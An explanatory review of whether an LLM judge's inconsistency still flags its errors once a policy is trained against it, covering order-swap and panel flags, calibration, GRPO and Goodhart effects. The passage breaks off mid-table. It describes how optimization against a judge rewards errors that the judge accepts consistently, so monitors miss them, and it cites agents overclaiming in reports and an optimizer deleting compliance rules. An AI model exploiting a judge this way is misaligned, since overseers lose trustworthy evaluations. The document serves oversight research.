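# Does a judge's inconsistency still flag its errors once a policy is trained against it?

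## What is a consistency flag, and what does training against a judge do?

Developers of AI systems often use one model, called a judge, to evaluate the work of another. The judge reads a question and either one answer or two competing answers, then returns a score or a verdict. Judges are faster and cheaper than human graders, and they can handle questions that have no answer key. Their verdicts help rank chatbots on public leaderboards, and some serve as the reward when developers train a new model.

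Judges also make mistakes, and without an answer key nobody can tell which verdicts are wrong. One inexpensive check is to get a second verdict on the same item and see whether it contradicts the first. A consistency flag is a warning raised when repeated or varied judgments of one item disagree.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an example of what such a flag can do. They asked GPT-4 to compare two assistants' answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The integers run from −14 to 4, so there are 19. One assistant answered 19. The other found the right range but miscounted and answered 20. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, but it reproduced the second assistant's working, including the miscount, and chose 20. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question without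 either answer, it arrived at 19. The conflict between GPT-4's two results can be detected without an answer key.

Suppose someone instead swaps the two answers and asks for the comparison again. If GPT-4 now chooses 19, the contradiction exposes the error. If it copies the same miscount, the two verdicts agree and both are wrong. An error is unstable if some repeated or varied judgments would reverse it, and stable if the judge repeats it under every variation the flag tries, so that no warning appears. Stability therefore depends on the flag as well as the judge. For example, the judge could repeat the miscount after a swap, but the error could still be exposed when the judge has to solve the problem alone.

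### Judges and their formats

Zheng and colleagues distinguish two basic judging formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it, for instance from 1 to 10. Either format can include a reference solution, but consistency flags matter most when none exists.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes a single judgment as a random draw. The inputs are the question, the candidate responses, the prompt that instructs the judge, and settings such as the choice of model and the order of the responses. The judgment may change if any input changes, or if the judge is run again on the same inputs. This description fits a prompted language model, which generates its words partly at random.

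It fits a reward model less well. A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences to give each output a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach one that outputs a single score r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. Training fits the scores to people's choices through the rule

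P(first response preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into 50% and a large difference into near certainty. The finished model is a fixed function of the text. The same response gets the same number on every reading, and because the model scores each response separately there is no order to swap. A consistency flag for a reward model needs a second reward model, or a changed version of the input.

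Judges of either kind can err in two directions, and the names for these errors are confusing. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses "false positive" for an incorrect solution that the judge marks correct. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, use "false negative" for much the same event, because they think of the judge as a detector that missed a corrupted claim. A plainer term for a bad output that the judge approves is "false accept". False accepts matter most in training, where the new model is rewarded for the judge's approval.

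### Ways to build the flag

The simplest flag is a repeat flip, a change of verdict when the same input is judged again. Yagubyan measures this with a flip rate, one minus the share of trials that gave the most common verdict. If 43 of 50 trials favour response A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 1 − 43/50, or 14%. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, removes many repeat flips but doesn't correct the underlying errors.

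An order flip is a change in a judge's verdict when the two responses swap positions. Zheng and colleagues found one on an open-ended question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first, saying each time that it was more detailed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which the prompt asks for two rhymes for "Moon" and the answer "Soon, Loon" appears first as response A and then as response B. A judge that prints "A" both times has reversed its verdict, because the letter now refers to the other answer.

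Repeating a comparison and swapping the order of the answers catch different faults. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always favours position A would be perfectly consistent across repeats but have the worst possible position bias. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both positions, and otherwise call a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, interprets such a tie as a sign that the judge cannot confidently tell the answers apart. That is a reasonable interpretation of inconsistent verdicts, but it doesn't show that consistent ones are correct.

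Changes of wording test whether a verdict depends on how the instructions are phrased. Yagubyan uses two prompts for the same decision. One calls the judge "an impartial judge", and the other calls it "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and tells it to think step by step. Ba and colleagues also change the criterion. Their standard prompt asks for the better response, while a stricter one adds that any material error should lose. One of their items asks for an eight-character password, and the candidates have ten and eight characters. A flip between these two prompts is weaker evidence of a mistake than a flip between two paraphrases, because the stricter prompt sets a somewhat different task.

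The answer format can vary too. A judge may pick a winner when it compares two responses directly but give them nearly equal marks when it scores them separately. The contradiction between GPT-4's verdict of 20 and its own solution of 19 is also an inconsistency between answer formats.

The last kind of flag, panel disagreement, is the spread of scores or verdicts among several judges on one output. For numerical scores, the standard deviation can measure this spread. For votes, Ba and colleagues include vote entropy among their measures. If a share p of the panel votes for one answer, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It equals 1 for an even split, about 0.72 for a vote of four to one, and 0 for a unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong. Zhou and Lin focus on cases where every judge on a panel accepts the same corrupted claim, such as a sentence with an altered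 year. They call this false consensus and note that no rule based on disagreement can catch it.

### Calibrating the flag

A raw flip rate has no fixed meaning. Yagubyan suggests marking questions as uncertain when their flip rate exceeds 20%. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a user needs gold labels to know how many errors it will find. A gold label is the best available verdict on an output, from an answer key, a human or a stronger evaluator, and is not used in the reward.

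To set a threshold for the flag, an evaluator runs the judge several times on each of a set of ordinary responses with gold labels and measures how often high flip rates coincide with wrong verdicts. The evaluator then chooses a threshold and keeps it fixed. Zhou and Lin take a similar approach with a panel-level warning. They split labelled claims into a calibration half and a deployment half, use the first half to decide whether the panel needs checking, and apply that decision unchanged to the second. Without the split, a threshold can look good merely because someone chose it to fit the items used to test it.

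The table below shows invented results for 100 verdicts, each repeated ten times. The left column gives the number of repeats that disagreed with the majority, and the majority verdict is compared with the gold label.

| Repeats against the majority | Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 or 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 0 | 4 | 52 | 56 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

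With a threshold of three dissenting repeats, the flag marks 24 items. Recall is the share of wrong verdicts that the flag marks, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of marked items that are wrong, here 12 of 24, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to one dissenting repeat raises recall to 16 of 20, or 80%, but reduces precision to 16 of 44, or about 36%. The four wrong verdicts in the row with no dissent are the stable errors for this flag, which misses them at any threshold.

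AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the flag's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher flag score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A useless flag has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of wrong and right verdicts. If items in the same row count as ties, the pairs in which the wrong verdict scores higher, plus half the ties, total 1,232, so the AUROC is 0.77.

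Precision depends on how common errors are. If the judge were wrong on 10 items in 100 instead of 20, and the higher threshold still caught 60% of the errors and still marked 15% of the correct verdicts, precision would fall from 50% to about 31%. Recall and AUROC would stay the same, since they change when errors become easier or harder to detect.

Such graded scores also work for yes-or-no judgments. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) takes 15 verdicts on each proposed solution to a problem and uses the share of REJECT votes as its score. It then records how many invalid and how many valid solutions the judge rejects at every threshold. This score measures the judge's vote more than its consistency, but the calibration works in the same way.

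### Training against a judge

The policy is the model being trained. Training it against a judge means adjusting it over many rounds so that the judge scores its outputs higher. In each round, the policy samples new outputs for a batch of prompts, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a reward model or directly from a prompted language model. Liu and colleagues cite a medical system in which GPT-4o supplied a binary reward for the correctness of answers.

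Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from where it began, so developers usually add a penalty for drift. The training objective becomes

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model would seldom have produced.

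Liu and colleagues give an exact solution to this trade-off, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Suppose the starting model produces two answers equally often, and the judge scores one of them 2 points higher. With τ = 1, the optimized policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other. With τ = 0.5, the ratio is about 55. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows the direction in which training moves the policy. The formula includes the starting model and the judge's score, but not true quality. The penalty limits how far the policy moves towards high scores, whether the change makes its answers better or worse.

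Several of the experiments on this subject use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates several outputs and the judge scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from every score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the judge accepts two outputs of eight, giving them 1 and the rest 0. The accepted two each get about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If one of the accepted two is a false accept, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. If the judge accepts all eight, every adjusted score is zero, so the group's scores don't change the policy.

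Best-of-n applies the same pressure without training. The policy generates n outputs, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose 1% of the policy's outputs are bad answers that the judge scores above all the others. The system returns one of these bad answers 1% of the time with n = 1 and about 63% of the time with n = 100, although neither model has changed.

### The question, and three flags to keep apart

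Calibration assumes that future responses will resemble past ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model's good predictions on the responses people originally compared do not guarantee good behaviour on the optimized policy's responses. The same problem applies to a consistency flag. Its 60% recall is for errors among ordinary responses, which training replaces with others.

Some drift occurs with any deployed flag, for instance when users bring new topics, and developers can respond by labelling a fresh sample. That drift has no particular connection to the judge's weaknesses, whereas training moves the responses in a direction set by the judge's own scores. There is some reason to expect training to favour errors that the judge makes consistently, since the policy is rewarded for them every time.

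The question is whether the flag still catches the same share of false accepts when the outputs come from the trained policy. Suppose a later batch of 100 verdicts again contains 20 wrong ones, with 2 in the top row of the table and 15 in the bottom. Recall at the higher threshold would be 10%, even though the judge and threshold hadn't changed. The flag would also raise fewer warnings, which could look like an improvement in the policy to someone without gold labels.

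Whether inconsistency still flags errors after training may depend on whose disagreement the flag measures. One kind of flag measures how much a single judge disagrees with itself across repeats, swaps or rewording, when that judge's verdict is also the reward. Another measures the spread in scores across a panel of judges, when the policy is trained on a combination of those scores, often the average. An output that every judge scores highly gets a high reward and shows little spread, whether or not it is good. Some methods also subtract the spread from the reward, which directly trains the policy to reduce it.

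The third flag compares the rewarded judge with held-out judges, whose verdicts play no part in the reward. The held-out judges may therefore still reject a bad output that exploits a quirk of the rewarded judge. How often they do depends on how different the judges are. Ba and colleagues warn that language-model judges may share training text, preference training and stylistic habits. A held-out judge with the same weakness as the rewarded judge will accept the same bad output.

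## How well does inconsistency flag a judge's errors on ordinary responses?

A judge's inconsistent verdicts on ordinary responses, those not optimized against the judge, are wrong more often than its consistent ones. But judges also make many errors consistently, and how many errors an inconsistency flag misses depends on the flag, the judge and the task.

### How often judges contradict themselves

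Norman and colleagues made the broadest measurement of judge consistency. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, all at temperature 0. For 17 of the judges, they ran each comparison three to five times and in both orders of the answers, on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, with verdicts from human experts. JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness.

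They measured stability across repeats with test-retest reliability, which equals 1 when a judge always repeats its verdicts and 0 when its repeats agree no more often than chance. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the highest score on MT-Bench, at 0.992. Yet swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench comparisons and 36.7% of JudgeBench comparisons. Checking for disagreement between repeats would therefore almost never flag this judge's verdicts, while checking for order flips would flag more than a third of them on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.958, but its verdict flipped with answer order on only 3.8% of comparisons there and 2.2% on JudgeBench.

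Order-flip rate is also a better guide to a judge's overall accuracy than test-retest reliability is. Across the 17 judges, the published figures show a correlation with JudgeBench accuracy of about −0.9 for order-flip rate and only about 0.3 for test-retest reliability. Someone without gold labels could therefore use order flips to choose between judges. Flagging errors is harder because it requires identifying which of a single judge's verdicts are wrong, and Norman and colleagues did not match flips to errors item by item.

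Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Yagubyan ran 50 trials on each of 29 questions at temperature 1, with two small OpenAI models as judges, and found an average flip rate of 13.6%. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 28% of the questions, but never flipped on roughly another 30%. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes flips more likely, and randomized the order of the answers between trials, so order may account for some of the flips. Because the study had no gold labels, it cannot show whether the unstable verdicts were wrong more often.

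One recent judge was rarely inconsistent across repeated runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents that had skipped some of their files admitted it in their reports. The judge ran eight times on each of 774 cases and gave the same verdict every time on 705 of them. Inconsistency across these runs could therefore flag at most the other 69 cases, and would miss any errors among the 705.

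How often a judge's verdicts are inconsistent depends on the task as well as the judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests judges on chatbot responses that contain advertising, with ratings on six dimensions. Swapping the order of the responses changed an average of 31.4% of verdicts across eight judges, and 24.4% for the most consistent judge. The average was 28.9% with labeled advertisements and 33.9% with unlabeled ones.

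### What an order swap catches

The JudgeBench results give a rough estimate of the order flip's recall, which is the share of a judge's errors that swapping the answers exposes. If one answer in a pair is correct and the judge reverses its choice after a swap, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. Half the order-flip rate is therefore the share of all verdicts that are errors a swap would expose, and dividing this by the judge's total error rate gives the recall. For Qwen 3 8B, half of the 36.7% flip rate is about 18%, and the total error rate is 35.5%, so a swap exposes about 52% of the errors.

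The table applies this calculation to five of the judges. The first three columns of figures come from the published JudgeBench results.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Order flips | Accuracy | Estimated share of errors exposed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 64.5% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% | 67.6% | 59% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 86.8% | 59% |
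| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 81.2% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 95.6% | 25% |

The estimates for all 17 judges lie between 25% and 59%. They are based on the assumptions that every flip is from one answer to the other, with no ties, and that accuracy is about the same in both orders. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is especially uncertain because it comes from only about 8 flips. Even so, the estimates suggest that swapping the order of the answers leaves a large share of every judge's errors undetected.

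Under the same assumptions, a single verdict on a pair that flips has a 50% chance of being wrong, whichever judge gave it. For Qwen 3 8B, that is only moderately above its usual error rate of 35.5%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which is wrong on 4.4% of pairs, a flip makes an error about 11 times as likely. A flip is therefore more informative for Claude Opus 4.6, even though flips identify a smaller share of its errors.

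Another way to use the flag is to accept only verdicts that stay the same when the two options are shown in the opposite order. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) tested this on an AI system that tries to improve machine-learning code. Before the system uses computing time on a change, a judge compares two proposed changes and predicts which will help more. The main test used 296 pairs in which one change had improved the code's measured performance and the other had not. Averaged over three judge models, the verdict was the same in both orders for 82.4% of pairs, and 79.5% of those verdicts were correct.

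Ji and Ding do not report the accuracy of a single judgment, but their figures imply it. The judge had to choose one of the two changes, so on the 17.6% of pairs where it reversed itself, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Its average accuracy over single judgments was therefore about 74%. Discarding the inconsistent verdicts raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points but left more than a sixth of the pairs without a verdict. Swapping the order exposed only about a third of the errors.

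The swap also exposed a smaller share of the judge's errors as the code accumulated successful changes. In Ji and Ding's larger set of 366 pairs, 76% of early verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and 82.8% of those were correct. Once the code contained three or more successful changes, 85% stayed the same, but only 56.9% of those were correct. These figures imply that the share of errors exposed by the swap fell from about 48% to about 17%, even though the judge appeared more consistent.

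Nobody had trained a policy against the judge in this experiment. Ji and Ding acknowledge that the later proposals may have been harder to assess. The result still shows that a flag can lose most of its recall when the items change.

### When a panel disagrees

Ba and colleagues tested how well panel disagreement flags errors. They compared the panel's majority vote on each item with the gold label, then measured how well several warning scores ranked the wrong verdicts above the right ones. The simplest score, vote entropy, depends only on how the votes split.

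They compared it with their own score, SCUR, which also uses the probability each judge assigns to its verdict. SCUR starts from a statistical model that predicts each judge's preference from the other judges' responses. The model yields three signals:

- how evenly balanced the predicted preference is (U);
- how uncertain the individual judges are, and how far their stated probabilities depart from the model's predictions (C);
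- how much the model expects a swapped order or a changed instruction to move the probabilities (S).

Each signal becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, relative to a reference set of unlabelled items. The combined score is

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3).

One very high percentile is enough to push the score close to 1. On HaluEval and MMLU, which had no swapped or reworded versions, the score uses only the first two signals. The AUROC figures below are averages over five random splits of each benchmark.

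| Benchmark | Type of judgment | Judges | Wrong majority votes | AUROC of vote entropy | AUROC of SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice correctness | 17 | 23.0% | 0.744 | 0.794 |
| HaluEval | Detecting made-up content | 6 | 19.4% | 0.667 | 0.732 |
| Chatbot Arena | Preference between chatbot answers | 17 | 34.3% | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| LLMBar | Instruction following | 5 | 37.1% | 0.585 | 0.654 |
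| LLMEval² | Preference between answers | 5 | 21.0% | 0.523 | 0.632 |

Vote entropy is useful on MMLU and close to worthless on LLMEval², although the LLMEval² figure is imprecise because each split had only 40 test items. Part of the difference between benchmarks may come from their labels. MMLU has an answer key, while Chatbot Arena records people's preferences, so some of the panel's "errors" there may be matters of taste that no flag could predict.

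Both scores help select verdicts that are more likely to be correct, but many of the selected verdicts are still wrong. On Chatbot Arena, 34.3% of all majority votes were wrong, compared with 25.2% in the half of items with the lowest vote entropy and 19.5% in the half with the lowest SCUR.

Errors are hardest for a panel flag to detect when nearly all the judges agree, so Ba and colleagues repeated the test on items where at least 80% of the judges chose the same answer. SCUR had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks, though the results for the two small ones varied widely. In a stricter test, they compared only items on which the same judges took the same sides. SCUR averaged an AUROC of 0.693 on this test, compared with exactly 0.5 for vote entropy, which is identical for all such items.

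In one case from Chatbot Arena, the panel voted unanimously for the wrong answer. Vote entropy was zero, but SCUR was 0.967 because the model estimated that the verdict was unusually sensitive to answer order. Some errors can therefore be detected from the probabilities behind the votes even when the votes agree. This requires access to those probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not expose.

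SCUR does not find every shared error. When Ba and colleagues selected items on which the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 0.8, SCUR's AUROC on LLMBar was 0.539, barely above chance. Adding judges also has limits because their mistakes overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim estimated in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items.

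### Errors that repeat

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how much of a model's error is stable. Despite the title, their models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were not judging but answering questions from professional finance exams and from a set of calculations on financial tables. For each question, the researchers made sets of three variants using up to ten kinds of change, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing, adding irrelevant text, and translating the question into another language.

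They scored the consistency of each set of answers as 1 − H/log n, where H is the entropy of the answers and n is their number. The score is 1 when all the answers match and about 0.59 when three of four match, so four answers to a multiple-choice question must all match to reach the usual threshold of 0.8.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency below 0.8 | 801 | 1,577 | 2,378 |
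| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 1,213 | 19,579 | 20,792 |
| Total | 2,014 | 21,156 | 23,170 |

Inconsistency was clearly informative, as the odds of an error were 8.2 times as high below the threshold as above it. But the flag caught only 801 of 2,014 errors, a recall of 40%, and about two-thirds of the answers it flagged were correct. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC, but this single threshold would give one of about 0.66, within the range of vote entropy on the judging benchmarks. Removing the flagged answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

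A stricter threshold hardly helps, since flagging every set with less than perfect consistency would still miss about 58% of the errors. Recall also varied greatly by type of question. At the 0.8 threshold, it was about 52% on the introductory exam for financial analysts but only 17% on the table calculations, where the models often repeated the same wrong number.

Results on answering questions may carry over to judging when the judge has to work out the answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that judges without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly. A judge that consistently makes the same mistake on a problem may therefore accept that mistake in someone else's solution.

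More consistent models are not necessarily more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. This audit, too, concerns answering questions rather than judging. The participants sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 for each question, which came from either competition mathematics or the graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark GPQA. Agreement among the 50 answers only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

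GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA. On average, 89% of its answers to a question matched the majority, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions. But GPT-4.1's majority answer was right less often, 48% of the time compared with 52% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%.

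By these figures, flagging agreement below 80% would catch about 29% of GPT-4.1's errors and 54% of GPT-4.1-mini's. The two models were about equally accurate, but the flag would catch nearly twice the share of errors from GPT-4.1-mini, which was less consistent. Ding suggests that training on human preferences can make a model concentrate on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the audit did not test this explanation.

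Judges can also be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same responses and agreed closely with one another. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and differed from it by about 28 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its score a little less often, for 92.3% of responses, and was somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.340 and an average difference of about 19 points.

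LLaMA-3-8B changed its score on only about 8 of the 300 responses when it scored them again, so flagging those changes could catch very few of its errors. Most of the errors came from scoring too generously. The study is small, and all the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. It shows that a judge can be highly repeatable and badly wrong, but not how common this is among stronger judges.

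Better models may not make consistent errors less common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. These errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models got larger, and all four detection methods they tested had clear weaknesses on them. A larger model may make fewer mistakes overall but repeat a higher proportion of them.

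Asking a judge to explain its verdict does not reliably expose such errors either. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges' explanations could support their verdicts, which is another form of consistency, even when people preferred the other response.

When a judge repeats the same wrong verdict, a stronger challenge, such as disputing the verdict, may still get the judge to change it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) separates a judge's stability under repeats, rewording and swaps from its stability when someone disputes the verdict, either once or persistently. All the judges tested changed their verdicts at substantial rates. A dispute could make a judge abandon a correct verdict as well as a wrong one, so each kind of challenge needs to be calibrated separately against gold labels.

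Before any training against the judge, a consistency flag catches only some of the judge's errors. Estimates of its recall in judging range from about 17% for order flips late in the code-improvement task to 59% for order flips with some judges on JudgeBench. A single general figure would be a poor baseline, because changing the judge or task can alter recall as much as training might. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to measure recall before and after it, using the same flag, judge and kind of task.

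## Why would training against a judge make its errors more consistent?

A policy gets a reward each time the judge accepts one of its outputs. A bad answer that the judge accepts on every run therefore gets twice the reward, on average, of one it accepts on half its runs, and training makes answers with higher rewards more common. Rerunning the judge on the same output can expose only the second kind of answer, because only its verdicts vary. If this argument is right, training should remove the errors that a consistency flag catches and keep the ones it misses.

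### Quality, bias and noise

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models groups of fallible evaluators, from hiring committees to language-model judges. The model splits each score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is the amount a judge adds to or subtracts from an output's score every time it judges that output. For example, a judge biased toward long answers gives a long answer the same bonus on every run. Noise varies between judgments of the same output.

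When a judge repeats a judgment, the noise changes but the quality and the bias stay the same. The average of many repeats therefore approaches quality plus bias, so a judge that favors long answers will still overrate them on average. A verdict that flips between repeats reveals noise but is not direct evidence of bias.

Noise changes a judge's verdict only when the response's quality plus the judge's bias is near the threshold for acceptance. Wrong verdicts tend to be common near that threshold, so verdicts that change when the judge is rerun can still flag errors on ordinary responses. Training moves outputs above the threshold, and a bad output with a large enough bias can end up as far above it as a good one, so the judge accepts it just as consistently.

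Whether an error counts as bias depends on what the flag varies. Arbuzov notes that swapping the order of two answers cancels a judge's preference for a position but not its preference for length. The swap moves the position bonus to the other answer, but the longer answer keeps its length bonus.

A bias that applies equally to every output has no effect on GRPO training, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group. Biases do harm when they favour some answers to a prompt over others.

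*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a case. An automatic optimizer was rewriting the prompt of an agent whose job included flagging missing tax clauses. A corrupted label made the agent's correct warnings look like mistakes, so the optimizer deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. The label would have produced only one wrong number in a one-off evaluation, but here the agent lost a capability because the optimizer used the label as a target.

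Unbiased noise does less damage than bias. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of how to combine several judges' scores, includes a control test in which some of the scores are the true score plus random noise. The combined scores improved as the share of these noisy scores rose, so the harm the study found elsewhere came from biased scores, not imprecise ones. The test involved no training.

### Selecting on a noisy score

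The highest of several imperfect scores tends to be an overestimate. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Writers on AI call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the two names as equivalent.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Let Q be the variance of quality and V the variance of the error. The best-scoring of n outputs then has a score that exceeds its true quality by an average of

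mₙ · V / √(Q + V),

where mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. Arbuzov gives an equivalent formula, as do Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and bias and noise each have a variance of 0.5. The best-scoring of 16 outputs scores about 2.5 points above average, of which 1.25 points are quality, 0.62 bias and 0.62 noise. Judging that output again redraws the noise, so its score falls by 0.62 on average, a drop that a repeat check can detect.

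If the judge scores each output ten times and the system picks the highest average, the winner has 1.42 points of quality, 0.71 of bias and 0.07 of noise. This choice is better than before, but bias now makes up about 90% of the overestimate, so scoring the winner again would reveal almost none of the overestimate.

Training over many rounds resembles this second procedure. A lucky verdict reinforces a bad answer once, but the policy keeps producing similar answers and the judge keeps scoring them, so the luck averages out. In practice, some luck remains because each round uses a limited number of outputs. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare the resulting fluctuations to genetic drift and show that they shrink with the square root of the number of outputs per prompt.

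Noise can also become bias when the same test items are used repeatedly. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with the same 16 questions throughout, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. The chance selection of questions had become a fixed part of the reward, so asking the same questions again would not have exposed the error. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

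Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) prove in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* that, for M independent scores with unbiased noise, the overstatement of the winner's score is at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) times the square root of the total noise variance. They also find that, for the same total number of items, scoring all candidates on shared items overstates the winner much less than scoring each candidate on separate items.

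The optimizer's curse explains why high-scoring outputs fall short of their scores, but not why heavy optimization can make outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise. If quality is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or bounded, true quality must keep rising with the reward. They observed that true quality eventually fell, so some other process caused the decline.

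One possible explanation is that the judge's errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so very large errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds a random discrepancy to the true goal and finds only a weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. With heavier tails, most of the highest-scoring outputs can be ones with enormous errors. Further optimization then lowers the true goal, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls strong Goodhart. A yes-or-no judge cannot give enormous scores, but it can accept a certain kind of bad answer more reliably than good ones.

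### Why high acceptance leaves little room for flips

Let p be the probability that a yes-or-no judge accepts a particular output. Two independent runs disagree if one accepts and the other rejects, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

If a judge accepts an output with probability p, two independent verdicts on that output disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and about 2% when p is 0.99. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the expected reward is p. An output with p near 1 therefore earns the most reward, and its verdict almost never flips.

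The same relationship limits the flip rate of a whole policy. Let m be the average of p over the policy's outputs. The average flip rate is 2m minus twice the average of p², and the average of p² equals m² plus the variance of p. Therefore

flip rate = 2m(1 − m) − 2 · Var(p) ≤ 2m(1 − m).

The inequality holds because 2p(1 − p) is a concave function of p, which means its average cannot exceed its value at the average p. If the judge accepts a policy's outputs 80% of the time, the flip rate can be at most 32%. At 95% acceptance the limit is 9.5%, and at 99% it is about 2%. These limits apply however the policy reached its acceptance rate.

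The bound applies to all outputs together, so it is looser for the bad ones alone. If a share e of the outputs is bad, the flag's recall is at most 2m(1 − m)/e. With 99% acceptance and 30% bad outputs, recall cannot exceed 6.6%. With 99% acceptance and 1% bad outputs, the formula gives no useful limit, since the few flips could all fall on the few bad outputs. Predicting which errors remain requires some account of how training changes the mix of errors.

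### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts each of these with probability 0.95. Another 36% are unstable errors, which the judge accepts with probability 0.5. The remaining 4% are errors it accepts with probability 0.98, which is high enough to count as stable here. An answer is flagged when two runs of the judge disagree on it.

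The drift-penalty formula from Liu and colleagues multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(p/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a smaller τ means stronger optimization.

| Penalty τ | Correct | Unstable errors | Stable errors | Average acceptance | Answers flagged | Recall |
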